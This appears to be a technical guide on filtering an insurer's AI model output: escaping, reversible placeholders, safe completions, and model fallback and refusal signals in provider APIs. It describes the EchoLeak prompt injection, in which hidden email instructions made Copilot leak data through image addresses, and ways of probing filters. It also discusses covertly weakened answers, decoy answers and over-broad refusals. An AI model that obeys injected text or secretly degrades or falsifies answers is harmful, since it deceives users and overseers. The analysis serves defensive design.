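Escaping for the wrong destination can create the problem the developer wanted to prevent. HTML escaping turns an ampersand into `&amp;`, which ends in a semicolon, and a shell uses semicolons to separate commands. MITRE describes a program that escapes a username for a web page and then uses the result in a shell command. An attacker can get a semicolon into that command by putting an ampersand in the username.

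Encoding text twice usually just makes it look wrong. If the insurer escapes the garage's name twice for a web page, the customer sees `O&#x27;Neill &amp; Sons &lt;Leeds&gt;`.

Decoding twice can be more dangerous. Suppose a message contains the characters `%26` as ordinary text. Percent-encoding turns them into `%2526`, and decoding once restores them. A second decoding turns them into an ampersand, which the next program may treat as a separator. *RFC 3986*, the standard for web addresses (Berners-Lee and colleagues, 2005), therefore forbids encoding or decoding the same string more than once.

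Some text needs two different layers of encoding because two programs will interpret it. To put the garage's name in a link, the application percent-encodes the name, builds the address, and then escapes the whole address for HTML. The browser undoes the layers in the opposite order. A command that one shell passes to a shell on another computer also needs two layers of quotation marks. Developers should add one layer for each program that interprets the text, starting with the layer for the last program to read it.

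### Images that carried data out of an assistant

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the case from public sources in *EchoLeak*. An outsider could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to put confidential details into the address of an image in its reply. The user's software loaded the image automatically, so the request carried the details to a server the outsider controlled without the user clicking on anything.

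Copilot's output filter removed external links, but it didn't recognise every way of writing one. The software also restricted where images could come from, but one of the permitted services could forward requests elsewhere.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Microsoft classified the flaw as a failure to neutralise output for the program that receives it (GCVE, 2025). It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

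Microsoft (2025) reports that after a researcher disclosed another data leak involving images, it blocked that route altogether and took similar steps against some untrusted links. It prefers fixed rules where possible because a rule can guarantee that a particular attack fails, whereas a detector only makes the attack less likely to succeed.

Escaping the image's markup would have helped, because the software would have shown the user a line of odd characters instead of loading an image. But an assistant that escapes all markup also loses its headings, lists and links. Percent-encoding the confidential details would not have helped, since the outsider's server could decode them.

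An application that needs formatting can instead use a sanitiser, a program that keeps only the tags on a short list of harmless ones and strips the rest. The insurer's list should not allow images from other sites. The sanitiser has to run last because, as OWASP warns, changing the text afterwards can easily undo the sanitising.

The problem has continued since Microsoft's fix. In 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in Claude's web-fetching tool, although its designers had tried to prevent such leaks.

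### Why escaping should apply to every output

The insurer would do better to escape every reply, not just those in which its filter detects dangerous markup. A filter has to recognise each dangerous form and can miss one, as happened with some of Copilot's links, while an escaping routine needs only a list of special characters. Escaping every reply also protects names like O'Neill, which no filter should flag.

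Escaping the output only when the filter fires would give a prober a new way to detect that it fired. They could ask the assistant to put one word in bold in every reply. Whether the word appeared in bold or with visible tags around it would then reveal whether the filter had fired on the draft. When the system escapes everything, the tags always appear, so the prober learns nothing from them. The decision to escape is then simulatable, meaning that anyone can predict it without seeing the draft.

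Conditional escaping also causes errors downstream, because a program that sometimes receives escaped text and sometimes raw text can't reliably tell which it has. If the program escapes everything, it escapes the flagged replies twice, but if it escapes nothing, it lets through any dangerous reply that the filter missed.

The output filter is usually the wrong place to escape text, because the text's destination often isn't known at that point. The cheat sheet on cross-site scripting describes this mistake in older web applications, where one central filter escaped all input. A surname might appear between tags on most pages but inside a script on one, and the filter couldn't distinguish between these uses. Developers who then added the correct escaping for the script got names like O\'Hara on the screen. OWASP's *Encode and Escape Data* advises escaping text just before it goes to the target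 system. For the insurer, escaping therefore belongs in the code that builds the chat page, the database query or the email.

The filter can still record any scripts it finds in the model's drafts. A script in a reply about a dented car suggests that someone has tampered with the claim file. The insurer's security team should know about the script even if escaping has made it harmless.

### How a reversible placeholder works

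There are two common ways to make a placeholder that an authorised system can reverse.

With a lookup table, the system picks a random code, such as PHONE_8c41e7, and stores it next to the real phone number. The code has no mathematical connection to the number, so nobody can recover the number from it without the table. The insurer has to protect the table and keep a backup. It can also delete an entry, which turns that code into an irreversible mask.

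Format-preserving encryption uses a secret key to turn a value into another value of the same format. For example, it could keep the 07 at the start of a British mobile number and replace the other nine digits with a different nine-digit sequence. The system doesn't have to store anything for each number, but anyone who steals the key can recover every number encrypted with it.

*Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) combines the two methods to protect what a user sends to an outside model. It encrypts phone and card numbers, and replaces names with realistic substitutes recorded in a table.

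Dates need extra care because most eight-digit strings aren't dates. There are 100 million such strings but only 73,049 days from 1900 to 2099. The system therefore numbers the valid dates, encrypts a date's number, and repeats the encryption until the result is also the number of a valid date.

In tests with 11,322 personal details, the system found 97.9% and protected 95.2% of those it found. If the two rates can be multiplied, about 7% of the details were exposed.

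### Who holds the key and where the original returns

In *Veil-Then-Reveal*, the key and the table stay on the user's device. The outside model works with substitutes. The device puts the real values back before the user reads the answer, which is safe because the user already knows them.

The insurer has the opposite problem, because the person reading the reply shouldn't see the number. The key or table should therefore stay in the claims team's system, out of reach of the model, the chat application and the customer's browser. That system should restore the number only when an authorised employee opens the record.

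A later step that restores encoded values automatically can undo the protection. Suppose the assistant drafts a letter containing PHONE_8c41e7, and the mail system restores every placeholder before printing. The customer then receives the phone number by post. The system should check who will read the result before it restores each value.

The system should also check the placeholder, since models sometimes alter placeholders or invent new ones. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a system that restores a placeholder only if it matches an entry in the private table and passes further checks. Otherwise the system leaves the placeholder unresolved, which may look untidy but avoids inserting the wrong person's details.

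*Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) measured how often restoration works. Two models wrote summaries and letters from artificial documents with placeholders, and a program Beskorovainyi built then put the originals back. It correctly restored at least 99% of the placeholders in English, but only 94.6% of those for names in Russian, where a name's ending changes with its role in the sentence.

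Missed values were a bigger problem for the existing tools. The best of them left at least one whole value visible in 58% of the English documents and 61% of the Russian ones. Beskorovainyi's own program left one visible in 0.2% and 0.3%, but he developed it on documents from the same generator, so it may do worse on real ones.

When the original details can be restored, the encoded text remains useful to a model until they are. *Say Something Else* (2026) compared ways of protecting private details across seven models. Replacing details with pseudonyms preserved 98.5% of the usefulness of unprotected text, while omitting them preserved 86.6%.

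### Fixed and fresh placeholders

A placeholder can hide a phone number and still reveal that two records contain the same one. Suppose the insurer sends five of the assistant's transcripts to an outside company for quality review, with each caller's phone number replaced. The insurer can use the same placeholder for a number every time, or create a new one for each session.

| Session | Subject | Fixed placeholder | Fresh placeholder |
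|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collision in an office car park | PHONE_8c41e7 | PHONE_2b90f6 |
| 2 | Cracked windscreen | PHONE_51aa03 | PHONE_e4173c |
| 3 | Collision at a roundabout | PHONE_8c41e7 | PHONE_77d2a8 |
| 4 | Cover after a driving ban | PHONE_8c41e7 | PHONE_09fc51 |
| 5 | Stolen car | PHONE_d2964b | PHONE_a35e0d |

With fixed placeholders, a reviewer can see that the same number appears in sessions 1, 3 and 4. If anything in the first transcript identifies Marta Silva, the reviewer also learns about her other collision and her driving ban.

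How often each placeholder appears also reveals information. If a reviewer has thousands of transcripts and knows that one car-hire firm calls far more often than anyone else, they can guess which placeholder stands for its number. They don't need the key, so stronger encryption doesn't prevent this.

With fresh placeholders, each code appears only once, so the reviewer can't tell from the codes whether there were five callers or one. But the insurer's fraud team can't tell either, so it can no longer use these transcripts to spot people who claim unusually often. The insurer could let the fraud team restore the numbers on its own system, or give it a separate set of fixed placeholders that the reviewers never see.

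Elmahallawy and colleagues derive a new key for each session from a master key, so each value gets a new placeholder every session and keeps it throughout that session.

The system can encode dates by shifting every date in a document by the same number of days, which normally preserves their order and the time between them. But a reader who learns one real date can usually work out the others.

Using the same placeholder for a number throughout a session can also let a customer confirm a guess. Suppose the assistant's reply contains a placeholder for the other driver's number, and the customer then types a colleague's number and asks the assistant to repeat it. If the same placeholder comes back, the customer knows that this colleague was the driver. With eight colleagues, this takes at most seven guesses. The insurer can prevent it by using a new random placeholder each time a number appears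 in text that the customer sees, or by leaving the number out.

### What encoding can't hide

The browser displays escaped characters in their normal form, so escaped instructions for forging a receipt read exactly like the original.

Writing text in a well-known code doesn't protect it either. Base64, for example, represents any data using 64 common characters. It turns the other driver's number, 07700 900417, into `MDc3MDAgOTAwNDE3`. Base64 has no key, so anyone can reverse it with a free tool, and language models can often read it directly. Microsoft uses this ability to defend against prompt injection by encoding outside documents in Base64, so that the model can distinguish them from the user's instructions.

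Base64 encoding can make a leak harder to catch, because a filter that searches for phone numbers won't match an encoded one. A system that expects encoded text should decode it before checking it, then escape the decoded text for its destination.

### Encoding the insurer's reply

The insurer's chat page should display the garage's markup as text, so that any script hidden in it does not run. If the customer needs a working link, the insurer's own code should build it after checking that the address starts with "https" and belongs to a known garage.

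The customer couldn't recover the other driver's number from a placeholder, so deleting the sentence is still better. A placeholder is more useful in the transcripts for outside reviewers, because the claims team can recover the number if a reviewer reports a problem with a conversation.

The claims system should receive the real number through a bound parameter. If the insurer has to send a copy of the record to another company, format-preserving encryption would produce a number that fits a digits-only field. But the encrypted number would look genuine, so the insurer should mark it as a placeholder in a separate field of the record.

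Neither kind of encoding helps with the forgery instructions, so the system still has to remove them, refuse, or get a different answer from another model.

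## Answering with a weaker model, a partial answer or a silently altered one

The insurer's customer still has no receipt, and a refusal won't help them get one. The system could instead give the safe part of an answer, let a weaker model reply, or give a deliberately poor answer without saying so.

### Partial answers

With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced a kind of partial answer it calls a safe completion. Its earlier models had learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how fragile that approach was. They asked o3, one of the earlier models, for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance in two ways. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise but refused when the request began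 "Tell me how to".

GPT-5 declined to give the figures even for the first wording. It referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to write a checklist of questions for suppliers.

OpenAI trains this behaviour in two stages, the first of which uses three types of example. The model learns to answer harmless requests in full and to give general information, but no working instructions, on restricted subjects. If even a partial answer would be unsafe, it learns to refuse, briefly explain why and suggest an alternative.

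In the second stage, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training to refuse rewards a model for correctly deciding whether to refuse. Safe-completion training instead scores the answer itself, for safety (s) and for helpfulness (h), each from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

r = h × s

Full instructions for a weapon score 0 for safety, so their reward is 0 however helpful they are. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, which gives a reward of 0.1. A refusal that suggests a useful alternative might score 0.6 for helpfulness, which raises the reward to 0.6.

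The formula also lets helpfulness make up for a small violation. An answer rated 0.8 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness scores 0.72 overall, more than the perfectly safe refusal with an alternative. Such training could therefore teach a model to accept minor violations.

OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activity to match. The policy now depends on whether the answer would make wrongdoing materially easier, rather than on whether the user is asking for advice on wrongdoing. For example, a user can get a broad overview of well-known car theft methods, but no instructions. Someone who says they intend to do harm gets a refusal, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

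### How well partial answers work

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, and a model graded the answers. They compared two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained on safe completions was safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe otherwise. On malicious requests, its safe answers scored more than a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe.

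Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 requests related to illegal activity. They used their own judgement, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Comparisons in which it was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Test model trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Same model trained on safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (trained to refuse) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (trained on safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

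The first two rows are better evidence for the method, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in much besides their safety training.

The newer models' mistakes were usually less serious. On 620 biology requests, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The grading model's helpfulness scores warrant some caution. Its scale gave a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with general safety advice 2 points, so a model could gain a point by adding unwanted safety advice. The human reviewers' preferences suggest that the improvement was real, but OpenAI ran both evaluations on its own models.

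*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a later method that makes refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests are refused.

Safe completions reduce the number of dangerous drafts, but they don't replace an output filter. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* shows content filtering as a separate layer around GPT-5. An operator who can't retrain a model could get a similar effect by having it rewrite flagged drafts in less detail.

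A prober usually learns more from a partial answer than from a fixed refusal. GPT-5's reply about fireworks listed the details it was withholding, which shows roughly where the boundary is. But the user had asked for each of those details, so the list revealed nothing from a private file. The insurer's assistant can likewise suggest asking the garage for a duplicate receipt, because the customer has already mentioned losing the original.

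### How people rate different refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight chatbot replies each. Each question came with an innocent or malicious motive. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for ways to offend people. Participants then saw one of five kinds of reply, which GPT-4o had written in advance.

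The first row of the table shows average scores for a full answer on a seven-point scale. The other rows show how far each alternative's scores differed from those averages.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Vague answer | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |
| Refusal with an alternative | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
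| Refusal with a reason | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Bare refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |

Zheng and colleagues call the vague answer "partial compliance" and recommend it because it reduced goodwill less than half as much as a bare refusal did. But they instructed GPT-4o to be vague or incomplete and never to say that it was leaving anything out, which is much closer to silent degradation than to a safe completion.

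Participants rated the vague answer as slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reason, which suggests that many of them didn't realise it was withholding anything. They also never had to rely on the answers. Some of the questions, such as one about the benefits of a balanced diet, can be answered well in general terms. The study shows that people like vague answers when nobody tells them what is missing, which is a weak argument for using them.

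The comparison between the open refusals is more useful to an operator. Adding a reason raised the transparency rating by about 1.5 points over a bare refusal, and offering an alternative raised the helpfulness rating by slightly more. The insurer's fixed refusal could do both by listing the common reasons and giving the claims team's number.

The participants' assigned motives had almost no effect on their ratings. People playing a malicious role were also happier with a full answer, so user satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a safeguard works.

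### Visible and silent safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but more safeguards. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. Opus 4.8 also answered requests flagged as suspected distillation, which means using one model's outputs to train another. Anthropic's own apps notified users of the switch.

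According to the original system card, which Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic would weaken Fable's answers to requests about building frontier language models instead of switching to another model. It would do this by methods such as changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

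Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable could speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but they do little to stop people willing to break them.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) points out that Anthropic's launch announcement listed the three visible categories and left out the silent one. Users found the silent category in the 319-page system card within hours. Late on 10 June, after a day of criticism, Anthropic announced that requests in that category would also fall back visibly to Opus 4.8.

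Anthropic defended its original choice, in a statement Willison also quotes, by saying that people can probe a visible safeguard. If a notice appears whenever the filter fires, a prober can keep changing a request until no notice appears. To withstand this, the filter has to block a wider range of requests, including many harmless ones. Anthropic said an invisible filter could be narrower, which allowed a quick launch with very few false positives. It nevertheless concluded that it had made the wrong tradeoff, because users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them and why.

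Some evidence suggests that notices help attackers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites work in which the UK AI Security Institute used an automated search to find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. The search relied only on whether the classifier had flagged each attempt. But Anthropic's statement gave no measurement of how much withholding notices would slow such a search.

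### The critics' case

Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who complained that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. That complaint still applies when the safeguard is visible, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category.

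Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called a model that secretly becomes less capable "categorically misaligned", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

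A silently weakened answer can also lead to false research findings. Suppose a researcher asks for a program to test a new training method and receives one slightly worse than the model could have written. The method performs badly because of the program, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the method doesn't work. Anthropic had described limiting the model's effectiveness and didn't say it would insert errors, but either could mislead the researcher.

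*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that users can't report a false positive they don't know about, so Anthropic would lose the complaints that had helped it improve earlier filters. A silent filter could also grow broader without anyone outside the company noticing. The damage to trust went well beyond 0.03% of traffic. The essay describes safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable at all because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard.

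Weakening a model while it runs can also cause faults. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early prototypes of the silent safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and what looked like distress in the model. The launched version didn't increase signs of distress.

### What visible fallback costs

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.03% for the silent safeguard, because a session can contain many requests and the visible filters covered more subjects.

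Many of the flagged requests were harmless. Understanding AI reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch the day after launch, though Fable answered it normally soon afterwards.

Anthropic made the filters broad on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, so that someone who gets slightly past the boundary still finds nothing dangerous. Fable's margin was much larger than any earlier Claude model's.

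Anthropic then made the filters even stricter. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos, after researchers at Amazon got past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models, and restored general access to Fable on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also flagged harmless programming and debugging more often.

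A false positive does less harm with fallback than with refusal, because the user still gets an answer. One commenter on the essay about silent safeguards described being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The work was so good that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without being notified.

Benchmark scores show how much the second model's answers matter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic measured the scores for the first two tests in the table, and the testing company Vals AI measured the other two.

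| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 with fallback | Fable 5, counting refusals as failures | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 80.3% | 80.0% | – | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | – | 82.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | – | 93.18% | 55.56% | – |
| Vals Index (mixed professional tasks) | – | 75.14% | 74.92% | – |

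Fable ranked second on GPQA Diamond with fallback and 94th without it, but fallback made almost no difference on the Vals Index. A severe loss for biologists or chemists can therefore go unnoticed in an average over many kinds of work.

Fable switched to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench and scored only 1.6 points above Opus, while Mythos scored 5.3 points above it. If the flagged tasks had been typical of the test, the switching should have put Fable about 1.1 points below Mythos, but it scored 3.7 points below. The stronger model may have helped most on the flagged tasks, or changing models partway through a task may have hurt performance. The test has only 89 tasks, so part of the difference could also be chance.

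Fallback also makes it harder to know what a test has measured. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't show how much the switch itself lowered the pass rate.

### Anthropic's current arrangement

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the rules for Fable 5 and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger a model switch without typing anything about a restricted subject.

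| Flagged request | What happens |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 may answer |
| Biology, chemistry and life sciences | Opus 5 may answer |
| Frontier model development | Opus 5 may answer |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Fable blocks the request, with no fallback |

In Anthropic's apps, a notice explains the switch and a label shows which model answered. The conversation stays with the Opus model until the user switches back. Switching back may not last, because the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the filter again, but editing it often helps.

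Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message or send it to a weaker model. This suits someone who would rather rephrase a question than get a weaker model's answer.

The second model has its own safeguards, so it can block the request too. Opus 5 also passes some flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, though *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that it does so less often than Fable 5 does.

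Anthropic says the filters are intentionally broad. It warns users to expect frequent switches in cybersecurity work and advises against using Fable for professional biology research.

The labels give a prober more information than a fixed refusal would. For a single request, the prober can see whether Fable, Opus 5 or Opus 4.8 answered, or whether the system blocked the request. These four outcomes can reveal up to 2 bits, twice the limit for a fixed refusal. An operator could hide the category by sending every flagged request to the same model.

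### When fallback is unsuitable

Falling back to a weaker model protects only against help that the weaker model can't give. When Anthropic investigated Amazon's report, it found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable. Sending such a request to Opus 4.8 would therefore have withheld very little.

The insurer has the same problem with the forgery instructions, because an older model could probably explain how to forge a receipt just as well. A second model with better safety training might refuse, but because of that training rather than its lower ability.

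Falling back to a second model is no better at protecting the other driver's phone number. If that model reads the same claim file, it can copy the number into its reply, so the insurer would have to filter that reply too.

### When silence stops a prober

A prober can learn from a silently altered answer only if they realize that the system altered it, which is hard when they don't know what a good answer looks like. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* gives the example of someone who asks a model to find security flaws in an online service and gets back a few trivial ones, or none. They may not be able to tell whether the system altered the answer or the service is secure.

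A weakened or altered answer is much easier to detect when the prober can check the result. The prober can run tests on a program to see whether it works, or try a false password and learn at once that it doesn't.

Small changes in quality take many requests to detect. Suppose a model normally completes 80% of one kind of programming task. If a safeguard lowers this to 60%, a prober needs about 80 attempts with the safeguard and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate falls only to 75%, they need about 1,100 of each.

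A rival laboratory can easily make 2,200 attempts, but most individual researchers would never run such a test. One commenter on the essay similarly argued that a determined state would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers, so the policy would mainly deceive ordinary people. Another replied that someone who has never seen the full-strength model do this work has nothing to compare the weakened answers with.

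If Fable's answers about training language models were clearly worse than those of Opus 4.8, a rival could still notice by sending both models the same tasks. To prevent detection, Anthropic would have had to keep Fable's weakened answers about as good as those of Opus 4.8. Those answers would then have helped the rival about as much as a visible switch to Opus 4.8, and the only remaining advantage of silence would have been to hide where the filter's boundary was.

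### Decoy answers and honest users

A decoy is a false answer that the system presents as genuine. For example, the insurer's assistant could give the customer a made-up phone number for the other driver. Like the lies in the database research, a decoy works only while it remains believable, and the customer can find out that the number is false by calling it once.

False positives are a bigger problem because attacks are rare. Suppose the insurer handles 100,000 conversations and 100 of them are attempts to probe the system. A filter that catches 95% of the attempts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other conversations would send decoys to 95 probers and about 500 honest customers.

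If the system refused instead, those 500 customers would know something had gone wrong and could call the claims team. With decoys, some of them would act on false information about their claims, and the insurer might not find out until a customer had missed a deadline or paid for the wrong repair.

Decoys, such as the false secrets that some teams planted in the hacking contest, are safer where an honest user has no reason to look. A fake password hidden in the assistant's instructions misleads hardly anyone except someone probing the system. A false answer to a customer's question is riskier, because even a suspicious question may come from someone who needs the truth.

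## Keeping streams, parsers and agents working

A customer who gets an odd reply can rephrase the question or phone the claims team, but the insurer's claims system can't do either.

### One record, four responses

Suppose the assistant writes this record after the conversation, with the other driver's phone number in international format:

```json
{
  "claim": "C-20418",
  "status": "open",
  "other_phone": 447700900417,
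  "garage": "O'Neill & Sons <Leeds>",
  "next_step": "2026-12-14"
}
```

The claims system requires all five fields, and the phone number must be numeric. The table shows what can go wrong if the output filter fires on this record, with two rows for masking because it can fail in two ways.

| Response | What the claims system gets | What breaks | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | `I can't send a reply to that.` | There is no object to read. | Report the outcome outside the record. |
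| Masking the raw text | `"other_phone": [PHONE NUMBER]` | The whole record is no longer valid JSON. | Parse the record first, then mask the field. |
| Masking the value | `"other_phone": "[PHONE NUMBER]"` | A number field contains text. | Allow an empty value and add a status field. |
| Escaping | `"garage": "O&#x27;Neill &amp; Sons &lt;Leeds&gt;"` | The record is valid, but the name is wrong. | Store the plain name and escape it on display. |
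| Fallback | An extra block before the record | A program that reads only the first block finds no text. | Select blocks by type, not by position. |

A filter that edits the raw text can replace the digits of one unquoted phone number without adding quotation marks, and the claims system then loses all five fields. Escaping the raw text can do just as much damage by turning the quotation marks around every field name into `&quot;`.

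If the filter escapes only the garage's name, nothing rejects the record, so the mistake is harder to notice. The insurer's web page then escapes the name a second time, and the customer sees the codes from the table.

For the masked phone number, the best repair is `null`, JSON's way of writing that a field has no value. OpenAI has a feature like Anthropic's for fixing the format of an answer, in which the developer supplies a schema, a description of the fields and their types. Every field has to be present, but the developer can let a field hold either a number or `null`. Since `null` could also mean that the file has no phone number, the record needs a second field to explain it:

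```json
{
  "claim": "C-20418",
  "status": "open",
  "other_phone": null,
  "other_phone_status": "withheld",
  "garage": "O'Neill & Sons <Leeds>",
  "next_step": "2026-12-14"
}
```

The insurer should remove the status field before sending the record to anyone who isn't allowed to know that the number exists.

Allowing `null` also makes the model less likely to invent a value. OpenAI warns that a model always tries to follow the schema and may make things up if the input is unrelated to it. If the insurer removes the phone number from the claim file but the schema accepts only a number, the model has to write some number.

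A schema constrains only what the model writes, so a filter that edits the record afterwards can still make the record invalid. The insurer should therefore check the record against the schema after filtering, just before the claims system receives it.

Masking one field at a time can make detection less accurate. AWS says its detector for personal data works better with context and advises against giving it single words or short phrases. Without its field name, 447700900417 could be an order number. The insurer could pass the whole record to the detector and then use the results to mask the separate fields. For a field that always holds a phone number, a rule based on the field's name is simpler and needs no detector.

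### How Anthropic's API reports a refusal

As of late 2026, a classifier's refusal comes back as a successful response, with HTTP status 200 and the `stop_reason` field set to `refusal`. Another field, `stop_details`, gives a category and an explanation.

The category can be one of the four kinds of flagged request listed in the previous section, or general harms. It can also be `null` if the refusal fits none of these. Anthropic describes `null` as a normal, permanent value, so a program should recognise a refusal by `stop_reason`, not by the category. The wording of the explanation can change, so the program may display it but shouldn't search it for particular phrases.

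If the classifier acts before the model has written anything, the response has no content, and a program that expects at least one block of text may crash. If it acts partway through, the text that the program has to discard could be the first half of a record:

`{"claim": "C-20418", "status": "open"`

Some parsers repair unfinished JSON by adding the missing bracket. The result would look like a complete record with two fields, so the program has to check `stop_reason` before parsing.

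The program also has to remove or rephrase the refused message, or start a new conversation. Otherwise, Anthropic warns, the classifier will keep refusing.

### Why monitoring misses refusals

Because these refusals arrive as successful responses, a monitor that counts HTTP errors does not count them. If the insurer processes 10,000 transcripts in an overnight batch and the classifier refuses 200 of them, the job reports 10,000 successes, but 200 claims have no record.

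Anthropic recommends logging every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, with an alert when the two counts diverge. The difference shows roughly how many refused requests never got an answer. Server-side fallback doesn't work in batches, so the insurer itself would have to collect the 200 refused transcripts and send them to another model.

Refusals can also distort tests of a model's ability. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains Inspect, a tool for running such tests. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a refused task typically scores zero by default, so it can't be told apart from one the model tried and failed. A tester can make Inspect raise an error instead, but with the default error settings, the first refusal then stops the whole test. An agent program that catches every error around its model calls may also hide the refusal again.

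### When another model takes over

When Anthropic's server-side fallback passes a refused request to a second model, the response contains a `fallback` block. The block records the model that declined, the model that took over and the refusal category. If the first model declined before writing anything, this block comes first in the response, which causes the failure in the last row of the table above.

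If the first model declines partway through a streamed reply, the second model continues from the text already sent. Part of the insurer's record could therefore come before the `fallback` block and the rest after it. The program then has to keep the partial text and join it to the rest, whereas after an ordinary refusal it has to discard it. Without streaming, the API drops the first model's partial text, and the second model starts again.

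When the customer sends the next message, the program sends the earlier conversation back to the API. It can't always return the blocks exactly as it received them.

| Block in the earlier reply | What to do on the next turn |
|---|---|
| `fallback` | Keep it in the same position |
| Text | Keep |
| Anything after the last `fallback` block | Keep |
| Reasoning or `connector_text` before that block | Drop |
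| A call to one of the developer's own tools before that block | Drop |
| A call to a tool that Anthropic runs, before that block | Keep it if its result is there, otherwise drop it |

The API uses the position of the `fallback` block to validate the reasoning before and after it. If a program sends back reasoning from both sides but omits or moves the block, the API rejects the request. Anthropic's software library can manage these blocks for developers.

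Later messages may go straight to the second model, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. Anthropic stores the name of the model that answered, along with a hash (a short code calculated from the conversation so far). For about an hour, requests in that conversation skip the first model if they have fallback switched on. This avoids paying for an attempt that would probably fail again.

These later replies contain no `fallback` block, because no model declined the request. A program that counts those blocks will undercount the answers from the weaker model. The model name and usage record in each response are more reliable. Sticky routing isn't guaranteed, so requests may go to the first model again at any time, and the program has to handle another refusal.

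Fallback can also fail if the second model has reached its rate limit. The program then gets the original refusal, possibly with the name of a model to try directly. An insurer that relies on fallback needs enough capacity on the second model for its busiest hour.

### How other providers signal a block

A program written for Anthropic's refusals won't recognise those of other providers.

| Service | Signal when it withholds output | Text that arrives |
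|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | HTTP 200 with `stop_reason: refusal` | None, or unfinished text |
| OpenAI, when the model declines | A separate `refusal` field or content part | An explanation outside the schema |
| OpenAI, when a filter stops the reply | `finish_reason: content_filter` | Possibly unfinished JSON |
| Google's Interactions API | HTTP 400 with the code `safety` | None |
| Google's generateContent interface | A `finishReason` such as `SAFETY` | None |
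| Microsoft Azure | HTTP 200 with `finish_reason: content_filter` | Usually none, but a stream may have delivered some |
| Amazon Bedrock | `stopReason: guardrail_intervened` | A prepared message or masked text |

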